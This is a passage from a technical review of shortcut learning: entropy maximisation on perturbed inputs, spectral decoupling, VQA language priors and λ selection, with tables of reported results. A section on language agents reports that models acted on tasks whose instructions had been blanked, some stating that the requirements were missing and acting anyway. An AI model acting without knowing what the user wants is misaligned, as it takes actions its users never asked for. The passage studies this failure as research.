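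### Question answering in new domains

Shinoda and colleagues tested the missing step directly. They reasoned that a model which becomes unsure when a perturbation removes syntax, for example, must be using syntax, and should therefore generalise better. They trained the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD with three random seeds, using four perturbations:

- **Function words deleted.** Remove words such as "the" and "of" from the question and the passage.
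- **Question deleted.** Keep only the passage.
- **Words shuffled.** Reorder the words within each sentence, but keep the answer's words together.
- **Sentences shuffled.** Reorder the sentences of the passage.

They trained one version of each model on each perturbation and another on all four. The models choose the answer's start and end from up to 384 positions, so the maximum entropy is 2 log 384, or 11.9. The table gives RoBERTa's average entropy on SQuAD.

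| Perturbation in training | Unperturbed | Function words deleted | Question deleted | Words shuffled | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Function words deleted | 1.1 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Question deleted | 1.1 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Words shuffled | 1.1 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Sentences shuffled | 1.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
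| All four | 1.1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

Entropy reached its maximum on every perturbation that RoBERTa had trained on. The model's F1 score on unperturbed SQuAD questions, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, stayed between 91.2 and 91.4. But the high entropy often didn't transfer to other perturbations. Training with deleted questions had almost no effect on entropy for the other three, and training with shuffled words only slightly raised entropy on shuffled sentences. Gupta and colleagues found similar gaps with their "invalid" class. A model trained to reject shuffled text also rejected 99.6% of alphabetically sorted text, but only 32.9% of text with words deleted.

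BERT's results were similar, except that its entropy on shuffled sentences stayed below 1.5 even after training on them. The λ selected for this perturbation was only 0.01. Shinoda and colleagues varied λ and found that BERT's F1 scores on ordinary and shuffled passages were strongly correlated. They concluded that BERT cannot distinguish the two. RoBERTa seems to detect the shuffling, as the two-feature model with an extra input could. That would explain how its predictions could be completely uncertain on shuffled passages while its answers to ordinary questions remained as accurate as before.

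Maximising entropy did not remove all information about the answer from the model's predictions. After training on all four perturbations, RoBERTa still had an F1 score of 34.8 on passages with shuffled sentences, although its entropy there was 11.90. Its most likely answer was often at least partly correct, even though it gave the possible answers almost equal probabilities.

Shinoda and colleagues then tested the models on five datasets from other domains: NewsQA (news articles), TriviaQA and SearchQA (quiz questions), HotpotQA (questions that require several facts) and Natural Questions (search queries). They also used AddSent and AddOneSent, two adversarial versions of SQuAD with a misleading sentence at the end of each passage. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores.

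| Perturbation in training | SearchQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA | TriviaQA | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| Function words deleted | 26.8 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 62.4 | 71.6 |
| Question deleted | 31.5 | 66.2 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.8 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| Words shuffled | 23.6 | 66.7 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 61.5 | 70.8 |
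| Sentences shuffled | 28.6 | 66.2 | 17.5 | 64.7 | 61.4 | 62.2 | 71.6 |
| All four | 14.4 | 66.5 | 25.3 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 71.4 |

Shinoda and colleagues made 70 such comparisons for the two models. The largest gain was 0.8 points, less than the variation between seeds. But training on all four perturbations lowered RoBERTa's score from 61.8 to 25.3 on Natural Questions and from 30.7 to 14.4 on SearchQA. BERT lost at most 2.9 points on any dataset.

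The adversarial sets come closest to testing for shortcuts, because their extra sentences resemble the question without answering it. A model that matches words between question and passage should often choose the wrong sentence. RoBERTa's scores on these sets fell after every kind of training, by at most 1.2 points, so there is no sign that it relied less on matching words.

OOD scores measure reliance on shortcuts only indirectly. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) separately measures reliance on five question-answering shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, it calculates how much a model's accuracy drops on questions where the shortcut does not apply. For a large T5 model, the drop ranged from 0.35% to 15%. Shinoda and colleagues' training could therefore have weakened one shortcut without visibly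 raising the OOD scores, but their experiments provide no evidence that it did.

### Why the training failed

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the perturbed inputs are too unnatural. Shuffled or incomplete texts rarely occur in real datasets, so learning to be unsure about them may not help with natural questions from another domain. This could explain the lack of improvement, but it explains the damage less convincingly. A missing question is at least as unnatural as a passage with shuffled sentences, yet training with deleted questions did no harm.

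Another explanation, not Shinoda and colleagues' own, is that complete uncertainty was the wrong target for some perturbations. Shuffling sentences, for example, leaves the sentence with the answer intact, so the entropy term penalises a model for using core features to find the answer there. As a test of this idea, the table shows human performance on the perturbed questions beside RoBERTa's average change in F1 over the five other domains, calculated from the scores above.

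| Perturbation | Human F1 | RoBERTa's F1 before entropy training | Average change in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question deleted | 0.1 | 11.3 | +0.2 |
| Words shuffled | 10.8 | 29.3 | −2.4 |
| Function words deleted | 28.1 | 61.0 | −0.9 |
| Sentences shuffled | 53.2 | 87.3 | −9.5 |

Training caused no damage when the perturbation made the questions practically unanswerable, and the most damage when people could still answer more than half of them. But four perturbations are too few to establish a pattern, and the large average loss for shuffled sentences comes almost entirely from Natural Questions. On SearchQA, shuffling words did more damage than shuffling sentences, even though people could rarely answer the questions with shuffled words. Maximising entropy on questions that are still answerable may therefore explain part of the damage, but probably not all of it.

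It also does not explain why scores fell so much more on Natural Questions than on HotpotQA or NewsQA. Perhaps RoBERTa learnt to recognise shuffled passages by a cue that is also common in Natural Questions, such as abrupt transitions between sentences. This is consistent with RoBERTa's scores after training on shuffled sentences, which were 17.0 on shuffled SQuAD passages and 17.5 on unaltered Natural Questions passages. Its entropy on Natural Questions would help to test this explanation, but Shinoda and colleagues report entropy only for SQuAD.

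Even with unlimited data, the ideal solution preserves decisions only on the training distribution, so this kind of damage could still occur. The model may treat text from a new domain more like the perturbed inputs than like ordinary SQuAD questions.

The choice of λ could not prevent the damage either, because Shinoda and colleagues selected it by F1 on SQuAD itself, trying 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5 for each perturbation. The RoBERTa model that scored 17.5 on Natural Questions scored 91.3 on SQuAD, so this criterion would not have ruled it out. A smaller λ might have avoided the losses, but it is unclear whether it would have produced any gains.

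Deleting the question seems a more suitable perturbation, since it removes a core feature and leaves any shortcuts in the passage. RoBERTa may have shown no improvement because it had little confidence left to remove. Without a question, it already had an entropy of 8.3 and an F1 score of only 11.3 before the extra training. A missing question is also easy to recognise, so the model could become unsure in that case without changing how it answers complete questions.

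In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) designed a more specific perturbation for questions that require several facts. One example is the question of which country gained independence when World War II ended. If the passage includes Korea's independence in 1945 but not the year the war ended, a model may still answer "Korea" because it is the only country mentioned. To create such cases, they kept the sentence with the answer and removed other evidence.

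Maximising entropy on passages that lack evidence is meant to stop a model from answering confidently without it. Lee and colleagues found that this training also lowered the model's confidence when all the evidence was present, because its confidence on the two kinds of passage was correlated.

Lee and colleagues therefore gave the model a second output layer and trained it to answer from passages without the evidence, so that it would learn the shortcut. On the same passages, they trained the main output to differ from this biased one, which does not require the main output to become uniform. They also trained the main output on passages with all the evidence so that it would stay confident there. They report that the complete method answered questions better than their baselines on HotpotQA.

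### Large language models and missing instructions

Large language models usually generate text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes. Recent training therefore tends to teach them to abstain, for example by generating a reply that states that necessary information is missing or requests it. Abstaining differs from maximising entropy because a model can generate "I don't know" with a probability close to 1.

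Language models have had difficulty learning when to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested them on questions that were unanswerable, rested on false assumptions or lacked necessary details. Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones, with models such as GPT-4o and o1 only slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 8B. Those models are now old, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still describes current models as poor at abstaining. It cites findings that abstention training often fails to generalise across domains and that other fine-tuning can weaken abstention. The failure to generalise resembles the poor transfer between perturbations in Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, but it does not show whether learning to abstain makes a model rely less on shortcuts.

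Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They studied agents, language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (science experiments) and WebShop (an online shop). Partway through a task, they replaced its description with "xxxx" and left the history and current situation unchanged. The agent could act or ask for clarification.

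GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it did so 99.7% of the time when the next step seemed obvious and 28.9% when an important choice remained open. In 920 of its 960 actions in WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged that the requirements were missing but acted anyway.

In the recorded examples used for training, an agent can often predict the right action from the current situation alone. This makes the situation a shortcut, since it does not show what the user wants. To measure how much agents relied on it, Liu and colleagues replaced the original task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. As ordinary fine-tuning progressed, agents repeated the recorded action more often in most settings, even though their training data always included the full task.

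Their remedy compares how well the model predicts the same recorded response under two task descriptions. L_src is its average loss per token with the real task, and L_rep is its average loss with a similar but different task. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the added penalty is

λ max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ), where ρ = L_rep / L_src

and ρ₀ is the ratio before fine-tuning. If the losses start at 1.2 and 1.0, for example, ρ₀ is 1.2. When training has lowered L_src to 0.20, the model avoids the penalty as long as L_rep is at least 0.24. The response must remain harder to predict under the wrong task, but the model does not have to spread its probability evenly over all possible responses.

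Liu and colleagues trained each model three times and tested the method on tasks and product categories absent from training. Average success rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-8B, the clearest gain was in ScienceWorld, from 25.4% to 32.3%. Its gains of 4.5 points in ALFWorld and 3.7 in WebShop were about as large as the variation between runs.

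The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B also repeated unsuitable actions less often after the task changed. This is more direct evidence of weaker reliance on a shortcut than any earlier text experiment provides, but it supports comparing tasks rather than maximising entropy. Directly lowering the probability of the recorded response under the wrong task worked less well, with an average success rate of 43.5% for Qwen3-8B.

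The choice of replacement task was crucial. With random replacements, the success rate in ScienceWorld was 24.7%, slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the recorded response may already be unlikely given an unrelated task, so the penalty would have little to correct.

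## Is it the perturbed input, or only lower confidence?

Entropy maximisation lowers a model's confidence and trains it on inputs that lack some of their original content. If the model then relies less on a shortcut, either change could be the cause. Earlier results give some support to both explanations. On RCAD's altered images, label smoothing worked about as well as maximising entropy, so the alteration seemed to matter more than the training target. But label smoothing on unaltered images came close to RCAD's accuracy.

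### Control experiments

Two extra training runs can distinguish between the two explanations. One applies the same penalty to the unaltered input x. If this weakens the shortcut just as much, the perturbation is unnecessary. The other applies the penalty to an irrelevant perturbation, which changes the input but leaves the core feature in place. If this works equally well, it doesn't matter what the perturbation removes. Each run needs its own search for the best λ, because a value that suits altered inputs may be wrong for unaltered ones.

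Average accuracy can change for many reasons besides reliance on the shortcut, so the comparison also needs a direct measure of that reliance. The next table compares penalties at λ = 0.3 in the earlier two-feature example, where the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%. The last column shows how much the correct label's probability falls when the shortcut is reversed on an input where both features initially agree with the label.

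| Entropy term applied to | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Accuracy | Accuracy if the shortcut reverses | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 2.20 | 2.94 | 95% | 5% | 0.67 |
| x itself | 1.24 | 1.81 | 95% | 5% | 0.59 |
| x without the core feature | 1.65 | 1.41 | 90% | 90% | 0.40 |
| x without the shortcut | 0.77 | 2.56 | 95% | 5% | 0.82 |

Removing a feature the model doesn't use gives the same result as the second row. In this example, neither control changes any decision, so the benefit in the third row comes from removing the core feature.

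The last column also shows a problem with measuring reliance by probabilities. With the penalty on x, the fall is 0.59 instead of 0.67, although the shortcut still determines every decision. Halving both ERM weights would reduce the fall further, to 0.52. Any method that reduces confidence will tend to look better on such a measure, so researchers should also count how often the predicted label changes.

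### Measures of reliance

Yang and colleagues planted patterns in a few training images and measured the effect in two ways. Their spurious score is the share of test images on which adding the pattern raises the target class's probability by more than 1/K, where K is the number of classes. This score can fall merely because a model becomes less confident. Their spurious test accuracy is the accuracy on images from the other classes after the pattern is added to all of them. It depends only on the predicted labels, but it can also fall because the pattern makes images harder to recognise. Accuracy fell even in networks trained without the pattern, so the measure needs such a network as a baseline.

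They also devised a test for natural shortcuts. They removed all training images with a certain context, such as autumn, and then put back a few from a single class, such as aeroplanes. They then counted how many autumn images of other objects the network classified as aeroplanes. In five of nine trials with different contexts and classes, putting back ten images was enough to raise this number significantly.

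Weight decay and random input noise both lowered the spurious score for planted patterns and raised spurious test accuracy, with little harm to performance on clean images. Since accuracy rose too, lower confidence cannot explain the whole improvement. Neither method removed the correlation completely, but these results mean that claims about noise features need ordinary regularisation as a baseline.

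Reversing the correlation gives a clearer test, because a model that ignores the shortcut should be equally accurate before and after. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) sorts handwritten digits into two groups and gives each digit a colour that usually matches its label. It also flips a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. The paper's method, SITAR, compresses each image into internal dimensions and adds the most noise to those that correlate most with the label. It then trains the classifier to predict the correct label and keep its output stable despite the noise.

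| Training images whose colour matches the label | ERM, same correlation | ERM, reversed | SITAR, same correlation | SITAR, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4 | 73.8 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| 70% | 73.8 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| 90% | 83.2 | 27.3 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 70.3 |

ERM's accuracy collapses once colour is more reliable than shape, as the two-feature example suggests. SITAR avoids the collapse, but its accuracy is about five points lower than ERM's when colour carries no information. In that case, the noise probably falls on dimensions that describe shape, since nothing else correlates with the label.

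As an irrelevant-perturbation control, Pal and colleagues added equally strong noise to every dimension. This did not improve accuracy under the reversed correlation, whereas the targeted noise brought it close to that of a model without the shortcut. The untargeted noise was at least as strong on the colour dimension as the targeted noise, so strength alone cannot explain the difference. Evidently, the shape dimensions must remain more reliable than the colour for the noise to help. SITAR does not maximise entropy, but a study of entropy maximisation could use the same design.

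### Penalising large logits without a perturbation

Spectral decoupling is a strong candidate for the first control, because it limits confidence on unaltered inputs and can still reduce reliance on a shortcut. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) introduced it to correct an imbalance in how networks learn features. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as confidence grows. Once a network classifies an image with 99% confidence from its colour, that image contributes only 1/50 of the gradient it did at 50%, which leaves little gradient for learning about shape.

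Pezeshki and colleagues formalise this for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. If s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

Making one feature stronger weakens the response to the other. They prove this for two classes and two weakly coupled features of unequal strength.

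Spectral decoupling replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logit. With two classes and a single logit f(x), whose sign gives the predicted label, the loss is

−log p(y | x) + (λ/2) f(x)²

Let m be the margin, which is f(x) with its sign reversed if the correct label is −1. If the network can fit every training example separately, the loss on each is lowest when

λm = 1/(1 + e^m)

The equation is the same for every example, so they all end up with the same margin. The margin is 3.36 at λ = 0.01, which gives a confidence of 96.6%, and 1.63 at λ = 0.1, which gives 83.6%. A larger margin would not reduce the loss on an example, even if the shortcut classifies it easily.

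Label smoothing and the confidence penalty also favour a finite margin, but enforce it much less strongly. The table gives the preferred margin for two classes and the size of the gradient that pulls a margin of 12 back towards it.

| Penalty on x | Preferred margin | Gradient at a margin of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.000001 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.94 | 0.05 |
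| Spectral decoupling, λ = 0.1 | 1.63 | 1.2 |

If the confidence penalty failed, that would not prove that perturbed inputs are necessary, because a stronger penalty on the same unaltered inputs might succeed.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits with the same label noise as Pal and colleagues used. The colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares the two parts to find features with a stable relationship to the label.

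| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| IRM | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Spectral decoupling achieved this without altering any images, but it did not remove the shortcut. When Pezeshki and colleagues tested the networks on colour alone, with no digit, ERM and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both still relied on colour. The average entropy of their predictions was 0.00 for ERM and 0.41 for spectral decoupling. Because spectral decoupling lowered the network's confidence in the colour, the digit's shape could outweigh it when both were present.

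The theory explains this result only partly. With unlimited data, the penalty shrinks each logit but never changes its sign, so an ideal model would follow colour and score about 85% in training but only 10% in the test. A network that fitted every training example would score 100% in training. The actual network scored 70.0% in training, which matches neither case, so the result must depend on how training proceeds and on λ. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test environment to choose the settings for all the methods, which they stress is not possible in general.

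On CelebA, the face photographs where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. A method that uses group labels in training reached 87.78% on the worst group. This version of spectral decoupling pulls the logits towards a chosen value instead of zero. Each class has its own value and λ, so there are four settings to tune. The worst group, blond men, makes up 0.85% of the training images. A higher target for "blond" could improve this group's accuracy by making the network predict "blond" more often for everyone, even if it relied on gender as much as before.

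The penalty also raised accuracy under a multi-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Attributing RCAD's results under attack to its altered images would therefore require comparing it with such a penalty.

### Why large margins can favour a shortcut

A model can rely more on a shortcut than on the core feature, even if the core feature is always right and the shortcut adds no information. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain this with a linear model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each input has a core feature equal to the label (y = ±1), a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time, and many noise features. The shortcut is B times as large as the core feature.

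On data that a linear model can classify perfectly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy gradually approaches the max-margin solution, the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The core feature alone needs a weight of 1 to do this. If B is 10, the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1 to give a margin of 1 on the examples it classifies correctly. On the rest it gives a margin of −1, so the noise features must add 2.

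A rough calculation shows that a model that uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions can have much smaller weights than one that uses the perfect core feature. Suppose that the shortcut is wrong on 10 examples and there are 10,000 noise features with variance 1. Memorising the 10 examples adds about 10 × 2² / 10,000 = 0.004 to the squared length of the weight vector. The shortcut adds 0.1² = 0.01, so the total is 0.014, compared with 1 for the core feature. The noise weights slightly change the model's outputs on the other examples, but even doubling all the weights to compensate raises the total to only 0.056.

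Puli and colleagues trained such a model on 1,000 examples with 300 features and B = 10. Training accuracy reached 100%, but accuracy stayed below 40% when the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Their theorem requires enough noise features relative to the number of exceptions. If its unspecified constant were 1, it would require about 800 features, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't directly test the theorem.

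Requiring equal margins stops the model from using the shortcut in this problem. Let c and s be what the core feature and the shortcut add to the margin when both are right. The margin is c + s when the shortcut is right and c − s when it is wrong, so the two are equal only if s is zero. Puli and colleagues prove that the noise weights must also be zero if there are more examples than features.

They therefore tested four losses that stop rewarding margins above a threshold, including spectral decoupling. They argue that their account explains spectral decoupling's success better than gradient starvation does, because it still works on their linear problem, which violates an assumption in Pezeshki and colleagues' analysis. On Waterbirds, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% without altered images or group labels in training, although the researchers used group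 labels to choose its settings.

The explanation holds only if the core feature determines the label. But in the two-feature example the core feature is wrong 10% of the time, so a model that relies on it cannot give all examples the same positive margin. Spectral decoupling would then preserve the ideal model's decisions, and the shortcut would still determine them.

### Answering questions without looking at the image

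Visual question answering is the clearest test of the controls because the shortcut is easy to isolate. A model can often answer from the question alone. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) describes how models tend to answer "tennis" to any question that begins "What sport". Ordinary test sets don't reveal this because they contain the same patterns as the training data. VQA-CP rearranges the data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

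Ramakrishnan and colleagues add a second network, the adversary, which has access only to the main model's internal representation of the question. The adversary learns to predict the answer, while the question encoder, which produces the representation, learns to make this harder. A further term rewards the difference

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

The first entropy comes from the adversary and the second from the main model, so the encoder should leave the answer uncertain without the image and allow a confident answer with it. This addresses a weakness of plain entropy maximisation, which lowered confidence even on complete passages in Lee and colleagues' text experiments. The extra term updates only the encoder, because otherwise the adversary could lower its entropy by making arbitrary confident predictions, and the main model could become overconfident.

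Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that each term improved accuracy on VQA-CP and that combining them worked best. However, too strong a penalty removes useful information, such as the fact that the answer to a "What color" question should be a colour. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019) gives the example of a model trained with an adversary that answered "beach" when the answer should have been an animal. Another error was about the colour of mustard, where the usual answer would have been a good guess.

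Researchers can also pair a question with the wrong image and train the model against giving the original answer. *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering* (2020) takes this approach. In the two-feature example, the wrong image removes the core feature but leaves the shortcut in the question. The model should therefore not answer confidently, unless the wrong image happens to support the same answer.

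Gat, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers*, maximise functional entropy, which differs from predictive entropy. For a positive function g of a random input, it is

E[g log g] − E[g] log E[g]

where E is the average over inputs. If g is always 0.5, the functional entropy is zero. If g is 0.9 half the time and 0.1 otherwise, it is 0.18. A high value therefore indicates that the function varies with its input, not that each prediction is uncertain. Gat and colleagues use a mathematical bound that replaces this quantity with one based on gradients, and they aim to balance the contributions of image and question. They report state-of-the-art results for the time on VQA-CP.

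Perception-aware policy optimisation (2025) rewards a difference between a model's predictions on intact and masked images. This difference can be large even if the prediction on the masked image is not uniform. The model might also detect the mask and change its answer, so a large difference does not prove that it uses the right part of the intact image.

### Cues that made no visual sense

The most revealing controls come from work on HINT and SCR, two methods that fine-tune a model so that its answers are more sensitive to regions that people marked as important. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with two kinds of misleading cue. They created irrelevant cues by inverting the human scores, so that unimportant regions became important, and random cues by assigning every region a random score.

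They also tested a penalty that uses no cues. It adds a second loss in which the target score for every possible answer, including the correct one, is zero. This is a version of the first control, a penalty for confident answers on unaltered inputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. In the VQA v2 dataset, the common answers are similar in training and validation data.

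| Training | VQA-CP, training data | VQA-CP, test data | VQA v2, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Zero target on 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |
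| Zero target on all the data | 75.7 | 48.2 | 62.4 |

All the methods gained eight or nine points on the VQA-CP test data, whether or not the cues made sense. Even random cues that changed with every pass through the data gave an accuracy of 48.1% with HINT and 49.2% with SCR. Models trained with human cues and those trained with misleading ones were both right or both wrong on about 90% of test questions, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

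Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by reducing the model's reliance on how common each answer is in the training data. This fits the lower accuracy in training and on VQA v2, where favouring common answers still helps. Higher accuracy under a changed correlation therefore does not prove that the model uses the core feature better, since accuracy can also rise when the model relies less on a misleading correlation.

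They therefore measured how often a correct answer depended most on a region outside the three most relevant ones. Even after training with human cues, this happened for 70.24% of correct answers with HINT and 80.22% with SCR. Both figures were higher with misleading cues, so the human cues somewhat improved the models' use of the image, but without a visible effect on accuracy.

An ideal model would give the same answers with and without the zero target. If the correct answer's usual target is 1 and the extra target is 0, the combined loss is lowest at a score of 0.5, while wrong answers keep a score of 0, so the correct answer still scores highest. As with spectral decoupling on coloured digits, the gain must come from limited data or the course of training.

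In a later reply, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that the usual evaluation is unfair to such methods. They say the models receive processed image features that often lack the information needed to answer the question, so training them to use the marked region cannot help much. They report that the methods can be much more effective when the features do contain the relevant information. This is a good reason not to dismiss visual cues altogether, but it doesn't undermine the controls for the original results, because the gains in those controls appeared without meaningful cues.

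### When general regularisers work

A penalty designed without information about the shortcut can succeed only if the data favour the core feature in some other way. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies this for penalties on weights, not on predictive entropy. Its linear model receives known core features C, unknown core features U and shortcuts S. An ordinary penalty applies to both U and S because the model cannot distinguish them.

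The L2 penalty, which adds the squared weights to the loss, shrinks the weights of both the shortcut and the unidentified core features. The L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights, favours solutions with few non-zero weights, so it may increase reliance on a shortcut that can replace two core features.

A simple case shows when L2 removes the shortcut completely. Suppose S = δ_c C + δ_u U, and the penalty applies only to U and S. If the model gives S a weight t, it can keep its predictions unchanged by lowering the weight on U from β_u to β_u − δ_u t and adjusting the unpenalised weight on C. The penalty is then

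(β_u − δ_u t)² + t²

which is lowest at t = β_u δ_u / (1 + δ_u²). If U affects the label, t is zero only when δ_u is zero. The shortcut must be related to the known core features alone.

Hong and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data. All the penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with known core features. When it also correlated with unidentified core features or came directly from the label, only causal effect regularisation worked. That method penalises each feature according to an estimate of its effect on the label. In these experiments, the researchers set the estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which gave the method information that the others lacked.

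Their advice to standardise the features is less well supported. They state that standardising makes δ_c + δ_u equal to 1, which satisfies their condition for L1. But if C and U are independent with variance 1, setting δ_c to 0.6 and δ_u to 0.8 also gives S a variance of 1, and their sum is 1.4.

Results on real data were mixed. Suitable penalties reduced reliance on colour in handwritten digits. On MNLI, where the shortcut was negation words, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on them also made predictions worse. In data on intensive care length of stay, shortcuts that correlated strongly with the outcome were hard to suppress. The penalties were also less effective in a small neural network, even when the shortcut correlated only with known core features. These experiments do not test entropy maximisation, but they show why it depends on a perturbation that separates the core feature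 from the shortcut.

### Choosing λ without seeing the shortcut fail

λ is usually chosen by training with several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this can favour a model that still follows the shortcut. In the two-feature example, ERM has 95% accuracy on such data, while a model that has stopped following the shortcut has 90%. Choosing λ by validation accuracy would therefore give a value too small to change the decisions. Shinoda and colleagues selected λ on SQuAD alone, so they could not detect the losses in other domains when choosing it.

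A validation set with group labels lets researchers choose settings by worst-group accuracy, but someone must first identify the shortcut and label it. Puli and colleagues measured how much these labels help by selecting settings twice, once by worst-group accuracy and once by average accuracy with each class weighted equally, which requires no group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong, and σ-stitch is another of their four margin losses. CivilComments contains online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for toxicity. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on test data, with group labels before the slash and without them after it.

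| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

On CelebA, ERM gained 15.3 points from better selection alone. JTT gained 21.9, and without group labels it did worse than ERM. The margin losses were less sensitive to the selection method and beat ERM on every dataset with either method. Puli and colleagues used only two runs per result, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

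Average accuracy can be a reasonable guide here because the core feature should determine the label in these tasks, so the most accurate model does not need the shortcut. If the core feature is noisy, as in the two-feature example or the coloured digits, average accuracy favours models that use the shortcut.

The ERM baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. Puli and colleagues found that ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. Their best ERM model came from the thirteenth pass through the data, when its average loss was still about 0.4. It had not yet become extremely confident, so early stopping can have some of the same effect as a confidence penalty.

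Even with group labels, validation accuracy is uncertain. Suppose that the worst group has 100 validation images and that 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%. Each estimate has a standard error of four points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to score about 87% by chance. The final accuracy must therefore be measured on separate test data, and the selected λ may be no better than its neighbours.

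Reporting results for a range of λ avoids some of these problems and makes the controls easier to compare. In the two-feature example, accuracy with the shortcut reversed rises for some values of λ only when the perturbed input lacks the core feature.
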